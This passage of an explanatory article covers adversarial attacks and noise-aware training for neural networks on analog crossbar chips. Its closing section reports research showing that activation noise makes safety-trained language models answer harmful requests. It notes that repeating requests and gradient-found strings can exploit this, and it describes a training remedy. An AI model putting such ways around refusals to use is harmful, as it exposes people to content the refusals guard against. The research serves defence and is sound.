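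Tao and colleagues also point to the shape of the loss. Earlier research had found that adversarial training often ends in sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot, and a crossbar's errors act much like changes in the weights. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to changes in its input by tuning the weights precisely, but it doesn't require the network to keep working when those weights are slightly wrong. Hardware-aware training does, so the two are complementary.

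Tao and colleagues also replaced the crossbar with Gaussian noise, which they added in software after every layer and matched in size to the crossbar's errors. For networks trained at 2/255, the largest gain was just under 5 points, about half of what the crossbar gave. They take this as evidence that crossbar errors have protective properties that random noise lacks. The difference could also arise because the crossbar's errors are fixed, so an attacker who doesn't know about them always designs the attack for the wrong network.

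All the attacks in this study were non-adaptive. In the group's earlier tests on ordinary networks, an attack with the crossbar in the loop removed about three quarters of the gain on CIFAR-10 at 1/255. If such an attack removed the same share here, the best gain in the table would fall from 11.59 points to about 3, and the network would still have lost 8.57 points on ordinary images.

The gains look smaller still beside stronger adversarial training on exact hardware, which gave more protection for about the same loss of accuracy, even against an attacker who knew nothing about the crossbar. On CIFAR-10, the crossbar network trained at 2/255 was 75.98% accurate on ordinary images, almost the same as the software network trained at 6/255. Under PGD at 8/255, the software network was 37.69% accurate and the crossbar network 27.79%. On CIFAR-100, the software network trained at 6/255 was better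 in all three columns than the crossbar network trained at 2/255. The crossbar did better against the Square Attack, by about 5 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but those images lie just past the software network's class boundary.

On the less exact crossbar, the CIFAR-100 network adversarially trained at 2/255 was more accurate than the one trained at 6/255, both on ordinary images and under PGD at 2/255. Tao and colleagues recommend choosing the training budget and the hardware together. If the chip has already been chosen and is very inexact, mild adversarial training may be the better option. Training for attacks and hardware errors together might avoid some of the accuracy loss. According to *Adversarial training*, a University of Tokyo research page, adversarially trained models stay accurate when memory errors are added to their weights during training. Tao and colleagues did not train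 any of their networks for the crossbar's errors.

### Methods that cancel the errors

Most research on training for analog hardware aims to make the chip's outputs match the software's, and recent methods have come closer to doing so. This work does not address security. None of the three methods described here was tested against adversarial images, but each tries to reduce the errors on which the claimed defence depends.

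Ordinary noisy training prepares a network for one level of noise, and real chips don't stay at one level. Temperature and ageing change the noise over time, and it differs from one device to the next. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, found that a network trained for one level did best at that level and became less accurate on either side of it. Their method draws a new noise level for each training image:

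σ_image ~ N(α σ_chip, θ²)

Here σ_chip is the noise measured on the chip, α shifts the average level, and θ sets how much the level varies. For a chip with a noise level of 0.5, the best settings were an average of 0.225 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

The method's score is the area under its curve of accuracy against noise, as a share of the area under an upper-bound curve from networks that each trained at exactly the noise level of the test. On CIFAR-10, the score rose from 72.3% of this upper bound with ordinary noisy training to 97.3% with the method. For security, the range of noise that the network now tolerates matters most. Without that tolerance, a drifting chip would move away from the conditions the network had trained for, and some of the attacker's images would fail along with some of the ordinary ones.

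A second difficulty is that realistic models of a chip often have no usable gradient. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware*, ran the forward pass through a detailed simulation that included programming errors, read noise, heat, IR drop and converter rounding. The backward pass ignored all of it. For each layer, the software computes

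y = y_exact + constant( y_noisy − y_exact )

The value of y is the noisy result, but the software treats the term in brackets as a constant, so the gradient is that of the exact layer. The method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 5.3 percentage points.

The Purdue group and IBM used the same construction to attack chips. When Feng and colleagues instead sent the gradient through the noisy operations, a small GPT-2 language model barely learned. Its loss stayed around 4, compared with about 1 for the mixed method. Training uses the gradient for the weights and an attack uses the gradient for the input, so the result may not carry over to attacks. Still, it suggests that engineers who can train a network for a noisy chip also have most of the tools to attack it.

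In *ABNAT*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2027) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers use attention, a set of weights computed for each input that determine how much each part of the input influences the others. The researchers found that simulated noise distorts attention, mostly in the last layers, and that a network can learn to give correct answers even when its attention is badly distorted. Their method trains the noisy network to reproduce both the attention and the answers of a frozen, exact copy of the network. With 20% random variation in every device, a small image transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 2.09% without special training, 58.86% with ordinary noise-aware training and 70.14% with the new method.

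This method is interesting for security because it trains the noisy network to match an exact copy, which an attacker who has the weights can also run. The closer the noisy network's internal behaviour is to the copy's, the smaller the gradient mismatch should be, and the better an attack computed in software should transfer. The training may also smooth the network, making it harder to fool on any hardware. An experiment could separate the two effects by attacking the trained network in exact software and then testing the same images on the simulated chip.

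The results for language models were much worse. Yao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. At the same 20% variation, their method lowered the perplexity of Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights, from 2,330 to 941. Both values are too high for the model to be usable, so a chip for language models needs much less than 20% variation.

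### Refusals on noisy hardware

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and this behaviour may be more fragile than their fluency. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, studied errors in activations, the values that pass between a model's layers. The errors came from digital shortcuts that save computation, such as rounding activations or setting small ones to zero. They measured the errors from several such methods and found that random noise with a bell-shaped or more sharply peaked distribution describes them well. They then added noise of increasing strength to ten models with safety training.

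At each noise strength, ten models received 520 harmful requests, and their perplexity was measured on ordinary text. Without noise, most of the models refused nearly all the requests. As the noise grew, all ten answered many more, often while still writing fluently. Errors in the first few layers caused most of this increase. In those layers, activations from harmful requests formed a separate cluster without noise, but noise scattered them among the activations from harmless requests. The model may then no longer recognise which requests to refuse.

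With still more noise, the share of harmful answers fell again because the models produced gibberish. An evaluation of refusals on noisy hardware therefore has to report fluency too.

*The Rogue Scalpel* similarly reports that shifting a model's activations in a random direction raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

These are simulations of digital models and don't show how a language model would behave on an analog chip, but they still raise doubts about keeping some hardware noise as a defence. In IBM's study, noise in a layer's outputs protected image classifiers best for a given loss of accuracy, and noise in a language model's activations is much the same. The effect differs because an adversarial image depends on thousands of small, coordinated changes, which random errors can disturb. A harmful request may need no such tuning, and a random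 error can be enough to turn a refusal into an answer.

Fresh noise would also help someone who repeats a harmful request, just as it helps an attacker who resubmits an image. Repeated requests can already work on digital hardware, because language models often choose their words partly at random, but the noise would add randomness that a developer can't switch off. Some attacks on language models use gradients to find a string of text that makes the model comply. Noise might make such strings less reliable, but it might also weaken refusals for everyone else. IBM's simulated RoBERTa doesn't settle this, because that model classified sentences and had no refusals that noise could weaken.

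Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles hardware-aware training. The developer adds simulated errors to the sensitive early layers during safety training, so that the model learns to refuse despite them. In their tests, models trained this way kept refusing under several kinds of approximation and resisted attacks based on the models' gradients. On an analog chip, the developer would also have to allow for drift, because a model trained to refuse at one level of noise may not refuse at another.
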